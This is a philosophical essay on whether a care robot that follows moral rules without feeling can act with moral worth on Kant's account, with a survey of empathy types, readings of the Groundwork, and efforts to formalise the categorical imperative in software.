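# Can a robot that follows duty without empathy act morally? Kant and empathy-based ethics

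## The feelingless robot and the terms of the question

The eighteenth-century German philosopher Immanuel Kant held that an action has moral worth when a person does it from duty, meaning because it is right, and not from sympathy or any other inclination. Moral worth depends on the motive, so an action can be right and still lack it. Critics have answered that a robot could apply moral rules flawlessly and feel nothing, and that on Kant's view it would seem to act morally. Many people find that hard to believe, and some conclude that morality requires empathy, or at least concern for those the action affects.

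Suppose a care robot in a nursing home finds a patient on the floor beside her bed one night. It has the rule "help anyone who is injured" and applies it. It registers the blood on her forehead and the odd angle of her leg, leaves her lying as she is, covers her with a blanket, calls the night nurse and stays until the nurse comes. A good nurse would have done the same, but the robot feels nothing throughout.

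The example assumes that the robot feels nothing, which is not far-fetched. In *"All AIs are Psychopaths"?*, the legal scholar Nerantzi (2025) finds currently insufficient evidence that any AI is conscious or can feel pleasure or pain. The rest of the example is close to what engineers are trying to build. In *Machine Ethics in Care*, the philosopher Misselhorn (2024) lists reacting to falls among the tasks of home care systems. When she wrote, there were prototypes of these systems but no products on the market.

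### Four questions about one act

People who argue about such a robot often have different questions in mind, and they carry the answer to one over to another.

Whether the act was right depends on what the robot did and in what circumstances. The woman needed help and got the help she needed, so the answer is presumably yes. Had the robot hauled her upright with a broken hip, the same rule would have led to the wrong act. (Strictly, only a moral agent's actions are right or wrong, so anyone who denies that the robot is an agent should say that it did what would have been right for a nurse to do. Little hangs on this.)

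Moral worth is a separate question. Two nurses in the robot's place might give the same help, one because the ward manager is watching and the other because the woman is hurt and ought to have help. Most people would give credit only to the second. Kant describes this as the difference between conforming to duty and acting from it, but the idea of moral worth is also used outside his theory. *Moral worth*, Metz's survey of the debate, explains it simply as being creditworthy for doing the right thing. Philosophers disagree about which motive earns the credit. Sliwa, in *Moral Worth and Moral Knowledge*, requires both that the agent cares about doing what is right and that she knows this act to be right. On a rival view, it is enough that she responds to whatever makes the act right, such as the woman's pain, even if she never thinks of the act as "right". Neither view gives credit for doing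 the right thing by luck. To ask whether the robot deserves credit, one also has to ask whether it has a motive.

Another question is whether the robot is a moral agent, a being whose actions can be morally right or wrong and which can be answerable for them. The woman on the floor is a moral patient (not in the medical sense), a being that can be wronged and whose interests count. An infant is a moral patient but not yet a moral agent. Misselhorn would call the care robot an agent, but only in a functional sense. It represents its options and chooses among them by moral criteria, but its moral reasoning is only information processing. A full moral agent, on her account, also has consciousness, free will, the capacity to reflect on its norms and justify them, and responsibility for what it does. Nerantzi similarly distinguishes two senses of "autonomous". In robotics, a machine is autonomous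 if it can select actions that serve goals set in advance, while a person is autonomous in the stronger sense that she can reconsider her goals.

DeBaets (2014), in *Can a Robot Pursue the Good?*, names "empathy in action" as one of four things a machine would need to be a moral agent, along with a body, adaptive learning and an orientation toward the good. This differs from claiming that an act without empathy lacks moral worth. If DeBaets is right, a robot without empathy is not a moral agent, so it has no motives to assess.

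Finally, even if the robot is a moral agent, that does not settle whether it can be blamed or praised for a given act. A nurse who hands out the wrong pills because the pharmacist mislabelled the bottle is an agent and has done the wrong thing, but is not to blame. Misselhorn holds that a merely functional agent cannot bear responsibility for anything. On this view, if the robot drops the woman, her family will have to hold the manufacturer or the managers of the home responsible.

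A person can consistently hold that the robot did what it should have done, that it deserves no credit for the act, that it is not an agent in the full sense, and that any praise belongs to its engineers. She can also call it a limited agent and still think it makes no sense to blame it. Someone who asks "Does the robot act morally?" could be asking for any of these verdicts.

### What it is to follow a rule

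The robot follows a rule, but in a way so does a thermostat. The computer scientist Kowalski, in *The Louse and the Mars Explorer*, describes one that turns the heat on when the room is more than two degrees below the target and off when it is more than two degrees above. This rule describes the thermostat's behaviour, but nobody supposes that the thermostat contains the rule and consults it.

Yamada (2010) points out in *Rule Following* that whatever anyone does conforms to infinitely many rules, because any condition that happens to be true at the time can serve as a rule's "if". When the robot fetches a blanket to cover the injured woman on a Tuesday, it conforms both to "help anyone who is injured" and to "fetch blankets on Tuesdays".

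Unlike the thermostat, a chess program contains rules that produce its moves. It represents the positions of the pieces, works out which moves are permissible and picks the most promising. Misselhorn adds that its programmers could not have dictated every move, since such programs play far better than the people who write them. She also describes a moral counterpart, built by Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson, pioneers of machine ethics who drew on the duty-based theory of W. D. Ross. Their system scores each option from −2 to +2 for how far it violates or fulfils each of three duties: to respect the patient's autonomy, to do her no harm, and to benefit her. If a patient refuses an antibiotic on religious grounds and the likely complications are mild, accepting her refusal scores +2, −1 and −1, while trying further to persuade her scores −1, +1 and +1. There are eighteen such profiles. The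 program derived a principle from experts' verdicts on four of them, and this principle gave the correct answer on the other fourteen. The procedure ran in a Nao, a humanoid robot 58 centimetres tall, which reminds patients to take their medicine and can notify a doctor or nurse. A moral rule is therefore among the causes of what such a machine does.

Still, a robot can follow a rule without sharing the purpose for which the rule was written. Kowalski imagines a robot on Mars whose rules make it wander about, avoid places it has already visited, and report any sign of life to mission control. Its designers built it to find life, but for the robot, reporting life is just another action, like turning right. Similarly, the woman's welfare may be an end of the care robot's designers but not of the robot itself.

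Now compare a woman who has promised to drive her brother to hospital on Friday. On Friday she would rather sleep, and she gets up and drives him because she promised. If someone asked why she was up, she would mention the promise, and if her brother let her off she would go back to bed. Boghossian (2008), in *Epistemic Rules*, sets out what is going on in such a case under four conditions:

- she has in some way accepted the rule;
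- she acts correctly, relative to that acceptance, if she does what the rule prescribes when its condition holds, and incorrectly otherwise;
- her acceptance explains what she does;
- her acceptance also rationalises what she does: it is her reason, and it makes sense of the act.

A calculator meets all of these except the last. Its built-in rule for addition explains its answers, but the calculator does not act for reasons.

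Boghossian gives the example of a person who answers every email at once because a scientist who accepts the rule "answer email immediately" has programmed her brain to send replies in a zombie-like way. The rule is part of what causes her replies, but she is not following it. The care robot's case looks much like hers, with an engineer in place of the scientist and a processor in place of the brain. A critic will argue from this similarity that the robot isn't following its rule either. A defender will say that the scientist bypassed the person's own will, whereas the robot has no will to bypass.

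A rule can rationalise an act without justifying it. A gambler who bets on black after a long run of reds follows a rule in the full sense, but the rule is bad. The same would be true of a nurse who sincerely accepted "never touch a fallen patient until the manager arrives". Accepting a rule as one's reason may be necessary for moral worth, but it cannot be sufficient, because the rule may be terrible.

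It is unclear whether a program could ever meet the last condition. The dissertation *Rule-Based Explanations and the Philosophy of Mind* says that everyday rule-following involves treating some form of words as a standard for one's behaviour and deciding whether to meet it. It concludes that the "rules" of a computer program are something different, unless someone can show that they produce the same relation to a standard. The philosopher George (2006), replying to a member of the public who thought that a chess computer does not follow the rules of chess, was unconvinced by the reasons offered, because human bodies and brains also behave in accordance with laws of nature. This reply defeats the argument that nothing governed by physical law can follow a rule, but it does not show that the chess computer follows one.

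Human rule-following is also hard to explain. The promise-keeper plainly differs from the thermostat, but philosophers have no agreed account of what her acceptance of a rule consists in. Boghossian finds the ordinary picture of rule-following compelling but cannot rid himself of a worry about whether it is intelligible. If accepting a rule consists in having an intention, and intentions get their content from rules for using the symbols of thought, then every explanation of how someone follows a rule presupposes another case of rule-following.

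### Kinds of empathy

"Empathy" is at least as ambiguous as "following a rule". It could refer to any of several quite different reactions the night nurse may have when she comes in and sees the woman on the floor.

She may notice the clenched jaw and conclude that the woman is in pain and afraid of being moved. This is cognitive empathy, working out what another being thinks or feels. Quick (2022), in *Empathizing and Sympathizing With Robots*, stresses that this involves little, since someone who sees a stranger crying can infer that the stranger is sad without feeling sad or caring.

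The nurse may feel a jolt of fear herself because the woman is afraid. Affective empathy is feeling something like what another being feels because that being feels it. The *Empathy* entry of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the empathiser must be aware that the feeling is a response to the other's situation. Writers differ over how close the match has to be. The psychologist Martin Hoffman requires only that the feeling suit the other's situation better than one's own. By his definition, the nurse could empathise with a dazed, cheerful patient who doesn't know that her hip is broken.

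Sharing a feeling without that awareness is emotional contagion. The nurse walks into a ward full of panicking people and starts to panic, perhaps without noticing why, and the panic seems to be her own. A newborn that cries because another newborn is crying is probably experiencing emotional contagion.

Or the sight of the blood upsets her, and she mainly wants to stop being upset. Psychologists call this personal distress. The other person's trouble causes it, but the focus is on oneself, and leaving the room might relieve it just as much as helping would. Affective empathy can turn into personal distress when the shared feeling becomes overwhelming.

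Finally, she may be sorry for the woman and want her out of pain. This is empathic concern, also called sympathy or compassion, which means caring about another's welfare for the other's sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that it does not require a matching emotion. A calm nurse can therefore be as concerned as one who is shaken.

A real nurse might go through most of these in a minute, which is one reason early researchers tended to group them together. The terms are still not settled. Maibom, in *Affective Empathy*, observes that when social psychologists talk of empathy, they mainly mean what philosophers call sympathy. Two people who agree that "morality requires empathy" may therefore mean different things by "empathy".

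It seems the robot could have cognitive empathy, since working out that someone is in pain doesn't require feeling pain. Nerantzi quotes researchers who want computer models that predict and explain human emotions but see no point in giving the machines emotions of their own. However, she holds that nobody can understand what it means to harm someone without having experienced pain. If she is right, the robot could label the woman's state correctly every time and still not understand what is bad about it.

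Contagion, affective empathy and personal distress are all feelings, so the robot lacks them by definition. Whether it also lacks empathic concern is less clear. For Quick, sympathy requires feeling for the victim, some form of empathy, and the judgements that the trouble is serious, that the victim is not at fault (or has an excuse), and that the victim matters to oneself. On that account the robot can only display sympathy, for example by saying "I am sorry to hear that" or putting a hand on the victim's shoulder. Quick treats this display as an optional part of sympathy and the easiest to build into a machine at present. But someone might think that caring about a person for her own sake can consist in a settled aim, without any feeling. The definition of concern would then not exclude the robot, and one would have to ask whether the aim was really the robot's.

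Anyone who faults the robot for lacking empathy has to say which of these kinds they mean. The robot may well have cognitive empathy. It lacks contagion and personal distress, but many good nurses feel neither on an ordinary shift, and nobody thinks less of them for it. The objection must therefore be that the robot lacks affective empathy or concern.

### The possible answers

One view is that the care robot does not meet Kant's standard, because whatever goes on inside it falls short of what Kant means by acting from duty. Another is that it does meet the standard, so a thing that feels nothing can act morally. A third view agrees that the robot meets the standard but finds it incredible that such a machine acts morally, and concludes that Kant's standard is wrong.

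## What Kant means by acting from duty

In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant develops his standard for moral action from a claim he expects ordinary people to accept: nothing is good without limitation except a good will. Intelligence, courage and self-control are usually good, but they make a wicked person worse. A calm villain is more dangerous than one who panics, and we also find him more abominable. Money, health and happiness can have bad effects too, for example by making people arrogant.

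For Kant, a good will is good because of how it wills, not because of what it achieves. Suppose the night nurse does everything she can for the woman on the floor, and the woman dies anyway. The nurse's will is worth as much as if the woman had lived. Good wishes alone would not be enough, because Kant means a will that uses every means in its power.

For Kant, duty is the form a good will takes in beings who face hindrances. Human beings have wants that can conflict with what is right, so they think of the right thing as something they ought to do. A perfectly good will, such as God's, would do the right thing of its own accord, so "ought" would not apply to it.

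### The shopkeeper, the philanthropist and the cold man

To isolate the motive of duty, Kant considers people who do what duty requires and asks why each of them does it.

Kant describes a shopkeeper who charges everyone the same price, even a child. The shopkeeper is honest because a bad reputation would hurt his business, and Kant does not suppose that he is fond of his customers. This case is easy to judge, because hardly anyone gives moral credit for honesty motivated by profit.

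It is harder to tell duty from inclination when a person simply wants to do what happens to be her duty. Kant thinks that we have a duty to preserve our lives, and nearly all of us want to live anyway. The anxious care that most people take of themselves therefore has no moral worth. But imagine a man whose misfortunes have taken away his taste for life. He wishes for death and keeps himself alive all the same, neither from love of life nor from fear but because he thinks it his duty. Now, Kant says, his maxim has moral content. (A reader who doubts that there is such a duty can still follow the example. The want has gone, and the man does the act without it.)

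Kant's next example is the philanthropist, someone so sympathetic that he enjoys spreading happiness, with no thought of vanity or profit. Unlike the shopkeeper, who wants his customers' money, the philanthropist really does want other people to be happy. Kant agrees that such actions are right and calls them amiable, but he denies that they have moral worth. He puts sympathy on the same footing as the desire for honour, which deserves "praise and encouragement, but not esteem" when it happens to lead to something useful.

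Kant then imagines the same man so overcome by grief that other people's troubles no longer move him. He still has the means to help, and he makes himself help solely from duty. According to Kant, his action now has moral worth for the first time.

Kant's last example is a man who has never had much sympathy. He is honest but cold by temperament and indifferent to the sufferings of others, perhaps because he bears his own patiently and expects them to do the same. Kant asks whether such a man could find in himself a source of far higher worth than a good-natured temperament could give him, and answers "By all means!" For Kant, the worth of character begins when the man does good from duty although he has no inclination to.

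Kant reads the biblical command to love one's neighbour, and even one's enemy, in the same way. Nobody can feel affection on demand, so the command must be to do good to them. He calls this "practical" love and contrasts it with "pathological" love, which simply means love that depends on feeling.

### Why sympathy is right only by luck

Kant argues in the preface that if someone does what the moral law requires but not for the law's sake, the agreement between her act and the law is "only contingent and precarious". He reasons that a motive unrelated to morality will sometimes produce right actions but more often wrong ones.

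If the shopkeeper could cheat a stranger and be sure that nobody would find out, his love of profit would be a reason to cheat. Sympathy can also lead to wrong action, though this is less obvious. *On the Value of Acting from the Motive of Duty* (Herman, 1981) gives the example of a sympathetic person who sees someone struggling with a heavy load and wants to help. The load is full of things stolen from the Museum of Fine Arts. His sympathy leads him to help a thief, just as it would have led him to help a neighbour with her shopping.

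Pomona College course notes on Herman's paper raise two objections to this. First, a properly sympathetic person would also feel for the victims of a theft and for the public. David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher who based morality on sentiment, could have made this objection. Second, a sense of duty can also lead people to do harm. Someone may think it his duty to send famine aid, and send so much that he ruins the farmers of the country he wants to help. Other people have done horrible things because they thought it was their duty. One student replied that a person who badly wants to do right will at least try to find out what is right. This is a fair reply, but it shows only that duty is more reliable than sympathy, since both can still lead people to act wrongly.

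The argument is stronger if it doesn't depend on how often each motive leads to wrong actions, since Kant's "more often" is an empirical claim and he offers no figures. Suppose a sympathetic woman lives in a village without thieves, where every kindness she does happens to be right. The rightness of her acts still plays no part in why she does them, and she would have done them just as readily if they had been wrong. Herman concludes that a moral motive must give the agent an interest in whether her action is right. When someone with that interest does the right thing, it is no coincidence. The famine donor is no counterexample, because what he did was not right, and the question of moral worth arises only for right actions.

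Two doubts remain. First, a person who wants to do right may still choose the right act by a lucky guess, so Sliwa also requires her to know that it is right. Second, someone who thinks it enough to respond to whatever makes an act right will say that the sympathetic nurse is not right by luck, because the nurse is responding to the woman's pain, which is a large part of what makes helping her right. Kant's argument counts against sympathy that responds only to pain, but it is less clear that it counts against sympathy that also takes other things into account.

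### The maxim and the law

From the cases Kant draws some propositions about duty. He numbers a second and a third but never says which is the first. His translator suggests the obvious candidate, that an action has moral worth only if the agent does it from duty. The second is that an action from duty has its worth in its maxim and not in the aim that the agent hopes to achieve. The third is that duty is the necessity of acting from respect for the law. (Respect is a feeling, but one that Kant believes reason itself produces.)

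A maxim is the principle on which an agent acts. It includes what she does, in what circumstances and for what end. Kant calls it subjective because she in fact acts on it, and it may reflect her ignorance or her desires. The law is the principle on which she ought to act. In one of Kant's examples, a man's maxim is to borrow money whenever he thinks he needs it and promise to repay it, although he knows he never will. Two people can do the same thing on different maxims. One shopkeeper charges fair prices as long as they bring in trade, and another charges them because he owes his customers fair treatment.

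Kant argues that moral worth cannot lie in an act's results, because other causes could have produced the same results without the will of a rational being. If the care robot has no will, it is such a cause. The blanket it fetches warms the woman as well as one fetched by a nurse, so the woman's warmth cannot be what gives a nurse's act moral worth.

Kant argues that if neither the agent's wants nor the results she hopes for guide her will, only the idea of law as such can, meaning the idea of a principle that holds for everyone. He explains this by distinguishing two kinds of "ought". "If you want to keep your customers, charge fair prices" is a hypothetical imperative, and a shopkeeper who no longer wants to keep his customers can ignore it. A categorical imperative binds him whatever he wants. Kant holds that there is only one categorical imperative, though he states it in several ways.

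The first formula is to act only on a maxim that you can also will as a universal law. The borrower's maxim fails because if everyone in need made promises without meaning to keep them, nobody would believe such promises, and there would be no point in making one. Kant also considers a prosperous man who harms nobody but refuses to help anyone. Kant grants that the human race could survive if everyone lived like that, and might even do better than it does now, when people talk about sympathy but cheat each other whenever they can. But the man cannot will his maxim as a universal law, because he may one day need help and would have deprived himself of any hope of it. The duty to help others therefore does not depend on liking them.

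The second formula requires us to treat humanity, in ourselves and in everyone else, always as an end and never merely as a means. "Humanity" here means rational nature, including the capacity to set one's own ends, rather than membership of a species. The borrower uses the lender merely as a means because the lender could not possibly agree to being treated that way. Satisfying the formula also takes more than leaving people alone. Kant says that if another person is an end in herself, her ends must as far as possible become mine too.

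### Giving oneself the law

A person could conform to duty the way a clerk conforms to office regulations. The clerk did not make the regulations, and he follows them because he wants his salary or fears dismissal. Kant thinks that if a law comes to us only from outside, we need some interest in obeying it, such as a reward or a threat, and so its "ought" is only hypothetical. He believes earlier attempts to explain morality failed because philosophers saw that duty binds us to laws but did not realize that the laws are our own.

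Kant calls this autonomy, and he calls the clerk's condition heteronomy. An autonomous person obeys the moral law because her own reason lays it down. She may not lay down whatever she likes, because her reason gives the law for every rational being, herself included. Kant observes that when we break a duty, we do not want our maxim to become a universal law. We want everyone else to keep the law while we make an exception for ourselves, just this once.

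Since autonomy rules out obeying for the sake of a reward, Kant says that the motive of duty rests on no interest. A person acting from duty can still care about what she does, because Kant distinguishes taking an interest in an action from acting from interest. Someone who acts from interest wants something that the action will get her, and uses reason only to work out how to get it. Someone who takes an interest in the action itself cares about doing it because it is right. Similarly, a judge should have no stake in the outcome of a trial but may care very much about deciding it well.

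The dutiful nurse is not indifferent to her patient, because her maxim includes the aim of getting the woman warm and out of pain. She is disinterested in that she does not first ask whether she feels like helping or what she will gain. Kant invites the misreading that she is indifferent when he writes that an action's worth is independent of any object of desire, but he is describing where that worth comes from, not what the agent should have in mind.

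### Whether sympathy spoils moral worth

The philanthropist's help has moral worth only after he loses his sympathy, and many readers have concluded that, for Kant, sympathy rules out moral worth. The poet and playwright Friedrich Schiller joked about this. "Gladly I serve my friends, but alas I do it with pleasure", complains a man who fears that he is therefore not virtuous. He is advised to try to despise his friends and then do with aversion what duty requires. On the usual interpretation, as Beiser describes it, Schiller is attributing to Kant the view that an action has moral worth only if the agent has no inclination to do it, so that help would have worth when given begrudgingly but not when given out of sympathy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Friedrich Schiller* calls this a caricature of Kant and adds that Schiller himself almost certainly did not believe it.

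The joke raises a real problem, because people often have several motives for one act. The nurse may help because it is right and also because she is fond of the patient. In 1979 the philosopher Richard Henson proposed two models of what it might mean to give her moral credit, which Banham (2011) goes through in *Richard Henson and Kant on Moral Worth*. The first, a fitness report, certifies that the nurse was in good moral condition when she acted. Her respect for duty would have been enough on its own to make her help, and her fondness does not count against her. The second, a battle citation, honours her for winning a fight, and she can earn it only if none of her other motives also led her to help. Henson finds the battle citation in the *Groundwork*, based on the example of the grieving philanthropist, and the fitness report in *The Metaphysics of Morals*, which Kant published more than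 a decade later.

Henson argues that the joke fails against both the *Groundwork* and *The Metaphysics of Morals* because it needs two premises, and Kant doesn't accept both in either book. The first is that an inclination to help robs the act of moral worth, and the second is that it is a moral failing to do one's duty without earning moral worth. On Henson's reading, Kant accepts only the first in the *Groundwork*. A soldier can deserve a medal for bravery, but he has no duty to look for battles in which to win one. Likewise, a man who enjoys helping his friends has no duty to make himself find it a struggle. In *The Metaphysics of Morals*, Henson thinks Kant accepts only the second premise, because some duties there consist in making something one's end, and a person who has not adopted the end has not done the duty. Henson accepts that this makes the two books inconsistent, and he attributes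 the inconsistency to Kant's not having thought enough about mixed motives.

Herman thinks that neither model fits the *Groundwork*. As *Barbara Herman and Kant on Moral Worth* (2011) reconstructs it, part of her argument is that Henson's models tie moral worth to the strength of the motive. If the nurse's sense of duty is strong enough tonight but would have given way if she had had a party to go to, that is a weakness in her character and counts against her virtue. But it is not obvious that she deserves any less credit for what she did tonight. On Herman's own account, an action has moral worth if the agent acted from the motive of duty, whatever other motives she had at the time.

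Duty often stays in the background, as what Herman calls a limiting condition. She compares it to thrift. A thrifty person who wants a car will not buy a needlessly expensive one, but thrift never makes him buy a car he doesn't want. Similarly, a person committed to duty checks whether the thing she wants to do is permissible, and if it is, she does it because she wants to. Unlike thrift, duty can also get her to act when she has no other wish to.

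Herman can then read Kant's statement that the grieving philanthropist's action has moral worth "for the first time" as a remark about this man in particular. On her reading, as long as he enjoyed helping, he helped without caring whether it was right. When the enjoyment stopped, he needed another reason, and he helped because it was right. The remark does not imply that someone who enjoys helping and also helps because it is right gets no credit.

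*Kant on duty in the groundwork* discusses Noa Latham's reply that we cannot make sense of a person who has several motives for an action but acts on only one of them. Latham concludes that Kant must mean what he seems to say, that duty has to be the sole motive. This seems hasty, because a man may like his neighbour and still visit him only to collect a debt. But Latham is right that Herman needs to explain what makes it true that the man went only for the money. The natural test is whether he would have gone even if he hadn't liked his neighbour, and this raises again Henson's question of whether the one motive was sufficient.

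Kant's wording leaves the matter unsettled. He says that the law outweighs inclination, or at least excludes it from the calculation when we choose. This fits Herman's reading, since a person can have an inclination and leave it out of the calculation. Other remarks fit Latham's reading. Kant says that anything empirical we add to moral concepts takes away from the worth of actions, and that an upright act done with no thought of advantage eclipses a similar act in which some other incentive played even a slight part.

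Herman's reading is still the better one because it fits Kant's purpose in using the cases. Kant says that duty is hard to tell apart from inclination when a person also wants to do the act, and he doubts that anyone can be certain of her own motives, even after the most strenuous self-examination. He takes away the philanthropist's sympathy to make sure that the philanthropist acts from duty. This need not imply that someone who feels sympathy cannot act from duty.

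Schiller's joke still has some force. According to the Pomona College notes, Herman shows at most that Kant has no objection to mixed motives. Kant still gives moral worth to the man who helps grudgingly from duty and denies it to the man who helps from affection alone. Hume would have thought this the wrong way round. People dislike accepting a favour from someone who resents giving it, and they don't ask him for another.

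### What follows for an agent without sympathy

Kant holds that a person who lacks sympathy can act with moral worth. The cold man does so, and Kant ranks his character above a merely good-natured temperament. The cold man lacks both affective empathy and feelings of concern. He presumably has some cognitive empathy, since he could hardly help people in distress without noticing their distress.

Kant does not claim that people are better off without sympathy. He thinks that sympathetic acts deserve praise and encouragement, and that some qualities of temperament make the work of a good will much easier. He does write in the *Groundwork* that every rational being must wish to be entirely free of inclinations, but Henson takes this to cover only inclinations that hinder us from doing our duty. Later, in *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason*, Kant calls natural inclinations good and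 says that trying to root them out would be harmful and blameworthy. Vilhauer (2022), in *Sages, Sympathy, and Suffering in Kant's Theory of Friendship*, even argues that Kant is committed to our suffering in sympathy with a friend whom we cannot help.

None of Kant's examples concerns an agent who feels nothing. The grieving man is full of sorrow, the man who wishes for death is wretched, and the cold man has his own sufferings. All of them have wants that might have led them to act otherwise. They also have wills. Kant holds that everything in nature works according to laws, but only a rational being has a will, which is the ability to act according to its idea of a law. The cold man's example therefore shows that, for Kant, the robot's lack of sympathy is no reason to deny its act moral worth, but it leaves open whether the robot has a will.

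## The objection that a rule-following robot would act morally, and Kant's reply from freedom

If the cold man can act with moral worth, a critic will ask why the care robot cannot. Neither feels sympathy for the woman on the floor, and both do right by her. The critic can turn this into an argument against Kant:

1. According to Kant, to act morally is to recognise what duty requires and to do it for that reason, and no inclination is needed.
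2. A robot that feels nothing could recognise what duty requires and do it for that reason.
3. A robot that feels nothing plainly does not act morally.
4. Therefore Kant's account of acting morally is wrong.

"Acting morally" here means doing something that has moral worth. The argument is valid, so a defender of Kant has to reject a premise. Most Kantians reject premise 2, because they think a robot has no will and so does nothing *for a reason*. Others reject premise 1 as a reading of Kant. Dieter Schönecker, for example, thinks Kant himself requires moral feeling. A Kantian could also reject premise 3 and say that a robot that really did its duty because it was its duty would deserve the credit, though this sounds strange. The critic accepts all three premises, and if she thinks morality rests on empathy, she can explain why premise 3 is true.

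Engineers and philosophers have put the most work into premise 2, because Kant's test for maxims looks like something a computer could run. Powers (2011), in *Prospects for a Kantian Machine*, argues that a rule-generating theory suits machines because computers can process rules. Manna and Nath (2021) report in *Kantian Moral Agency and the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* that he also thinks machines would have an advantage over us, because people often fail to do what they see they ought to do, whereas a machine's output would follow automatically from its conclusion.

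### A false promise in formal logic

Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, gives a formal proof that Kant's borrower acts wrongly. In Olson's version, Karli plans to get money for a trip from her friend Jan by promising to repay it, without intending to. Olson treats a maxim as an action together with a purpose. A maxim fails if, in a world where everyone acted on it, the action would no longer be an effective way to achieve the purpose.

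Olson's reading of Kant's test is one of several. On a rival reading, the maxim fails because promising would cease to exist, so nobody could make a false promise. That explains why false promises fail the test but not why murder does, since killing doesn't depend on a shared practice. Olson's reading can explain both. If everyone killed their rivals for a job, killing a rival would not get anyone a secure job, because another rival would soon kill the winner.

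The proof about the promise runs as follows:

1. *Universalise the maxim.* Olson replaces the names with variables, so that "Karli" becomes "everyone" and "Jan" becomes "someone". The result is ∀a (a wills to have travel money → ∃b (a makes a false promise to b)). In English, everyone who wants money to travel makes a false promise to somebody.
2. *Add some facts.* At least one other person wants money to travel. A promise to repay brings in money only if the lender believes it. Lenders believe such promises only if nobody makes false ones.
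3. *Let Karli will the universal law.* Somebody then makes a false promise, so lenders believe no promises, and promising does not bring in money. Olson assumes that whoever wills something also wills what follows from it. Karli therefore wills a world in which her promise does not get her the money.
4. *Let Karli will her own maxim in that world.* To do one thing for the sake of another, she must take the first to be a cause of the second. She therefore wills that her promise does get her the money.
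5. *Check for a contradiction.* Nobody can consistently will both, so the maxim is impermissible.

The argument is weak where it claims that lenders believe promises only if nobody makes false ones. People have broken countless promises to repay, and lending has survived. Taken literally, the claim also makes the universal law unnecessary, because Karli's own false promise would destroy all trust, and her maxim would defeat itself even if nobody else acted on it. Olson recognises that promising survives occasional breaches and that logic restricted to "all" and "some" cannot express this. He plans to add "most" and "few". If lenders stop believing promises once *most* borrowers lie, the contradiction depends on everyone doing what Karli does, as Kant intended.

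By Olson's logic, the prosperous man who never helps anyone also acts wrongly. In this case, Karli refuses to help others to have more leisure. The added facts are that everyone wants leisure and that nobody stays alive without some help, at least in infancy. If everyone adopted her maxim, nobody would help Karli and she would not be alive, but she has to be alive to will anything.

### Who words the maxim

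Olson's proofs start from maxims that a person has already put into words. A murderer could truthfully describe her act as destroying a collection of cells, and Olson concedes that the maxim might then pass.

Singh (2022), in *Automated Kantian Ethics*, ran into the same difficulty when programming Kant's test into a theorem prover (software that constructs and checks proofs). Singh's maxims include the circumstances as well as the act and the goal, which is closer to Kant but makes the test easy to cheat. Suppose a man adopts the maxim of lying for easy money whenever his name is John Doe, which it is. His maxim passes, presumably because too few people share his name for their lies to damage anyone's trust. To block it, the program would have to treat a person's name as morally irrelevant. Olson leaves circumstances out of maxims for this reason, while admitting that they play a part in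 moral reasoning.

Some maxims are too trivial to test, such as "When I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast to eat breakfast". Singh found that admitting such maxims made the whole system inconsistent, and therefore excludes maxims whose circumstances already contain the act or the goal. This seems reasonable, since nobody could use such a maxim to decide what to do.

The verdict also depends on which facts the programmer supplies. Singh's program can prove that lying is wrong and joking is permissible using the assumption that if everyone utters a certain falsehood, nobody will believe it. That disbelief would defeat the purpose of a liar, who needs someone to believe her, but not that of a joker.

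In a harder case, a murderer comes to the door and asks where his victim is. If everyone lied to murderers, murderers would stop believing the answers, so the lie seems to fail the test. But the philosopher Christine Korsgaard points out that a murderer who hopes for an honest answer must conceal his intentions. The maxim is therefore to lie to a liar, who thinks he has deceived you and so expects the truth. Singh's program proves that this version passes, but the result depends on the wording, which came from Korsgaard rather than the program.

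Powers distinguishes three ways of reading Kant's test, and each runs into a version of the same problem. If the test only checks consistency, the machine deduces its verdict by strict logic, but "everyone who needs money makes false promises" is not inconsistent until someone adds facts about trust. *Deontological Machine Ethics* (2005) suggests supplementing the test with subsidiary maxims and "buttressing" rules, but whoever chooses these rules then does a good part of the moral thinking.

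On a more flexible reading, the machine uses commonsense reasoning. It can hold that lenders usually believe promises, and withdraw the conclusion in a particular case while keeping the generalisation. McDonald (2022), in *AI, alignment, and the categorical imperative*, explains why Powers thinks Kant needs something like this. Kant's argument against suicide relies on the further principle that self-love serves to preserve life. This principle holds in general but has exceptions, and even Kant might permit someone to die to save people she loves. It is unclear how to state such a principle so that a machine can tell a real exception from an excuse.

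Powers's remaining suggestion is that moral deliberation resembles belief revision, so the machine checks whether a new maxim coheres with those it already accepts. A machine that had not yet accepted any maxims would have no reason to reject the first one it considered, however bad. If it had accepted only a thief's maxims, another theft would cohere with them. And when two maxims conflict, coherence alone does not determine which one to give up.

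Sanwoolu (2025), in *Kantian deontology for AI*, proposes leaving the wording of maxims to transformer models, the kind of neural network behind current language models. Sanwoolu thinks these models have a functional equivalent of the practical judgement that human beings use to notice which facts matter morally. This is plausible for wording maxims, since a model trained on human writing would probably describe John Doe's plan as lying for money and leave out his name. Much of the moral judgement would then come from the people who wrote the text, but children also learn from other people how to describe actions, and we do not conclude that they can never apply a moral principle. So the difficulty of wording maxims is a poor reason to reject premise 2.

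### Means and ends in a program

*A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (Bentzen and Lindner, 2018) starts from the formula of humanity instead. Its program receives a list of the persons involved, the available actions, what each action causes, whom each event helps or harms, and the goals of each action. An action treats someone as an end if at least one of its goals benefits her and none harms her. An action is permissible if everyone it treats as a means is also treated as an end.

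Bentzen and Lindner offer two definitions of treating someone as a means. On the narrow one, I treat you as a means if something that affects you helps to bring about my goal. On the broad one, I also do so if a direct consequence of my action affects you. The choice matters when a runaway tram is about to kill five people and a bystander can divert it onto a track where it will kill one. His death does nothing to save the five, so on the narrow definition the bystander does not use him and may divert the tram, but on the broad definition she may not. Bentzen and Lindner leave the choice of definition to whoever builds the model.

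The program forbids Bob to borrow 100 dollars from Alice if he plans never to repay her. More surprisingly, it forbids him to give Alice flowers if his only goal is to please Celia, who will enjoy seeing Alice happy. Nobody suffers, but Bob uses Alice's happiness without making it one of his goals. If the programmer adds Alice's happiness to Bob's goals, the gift becomes permissible.

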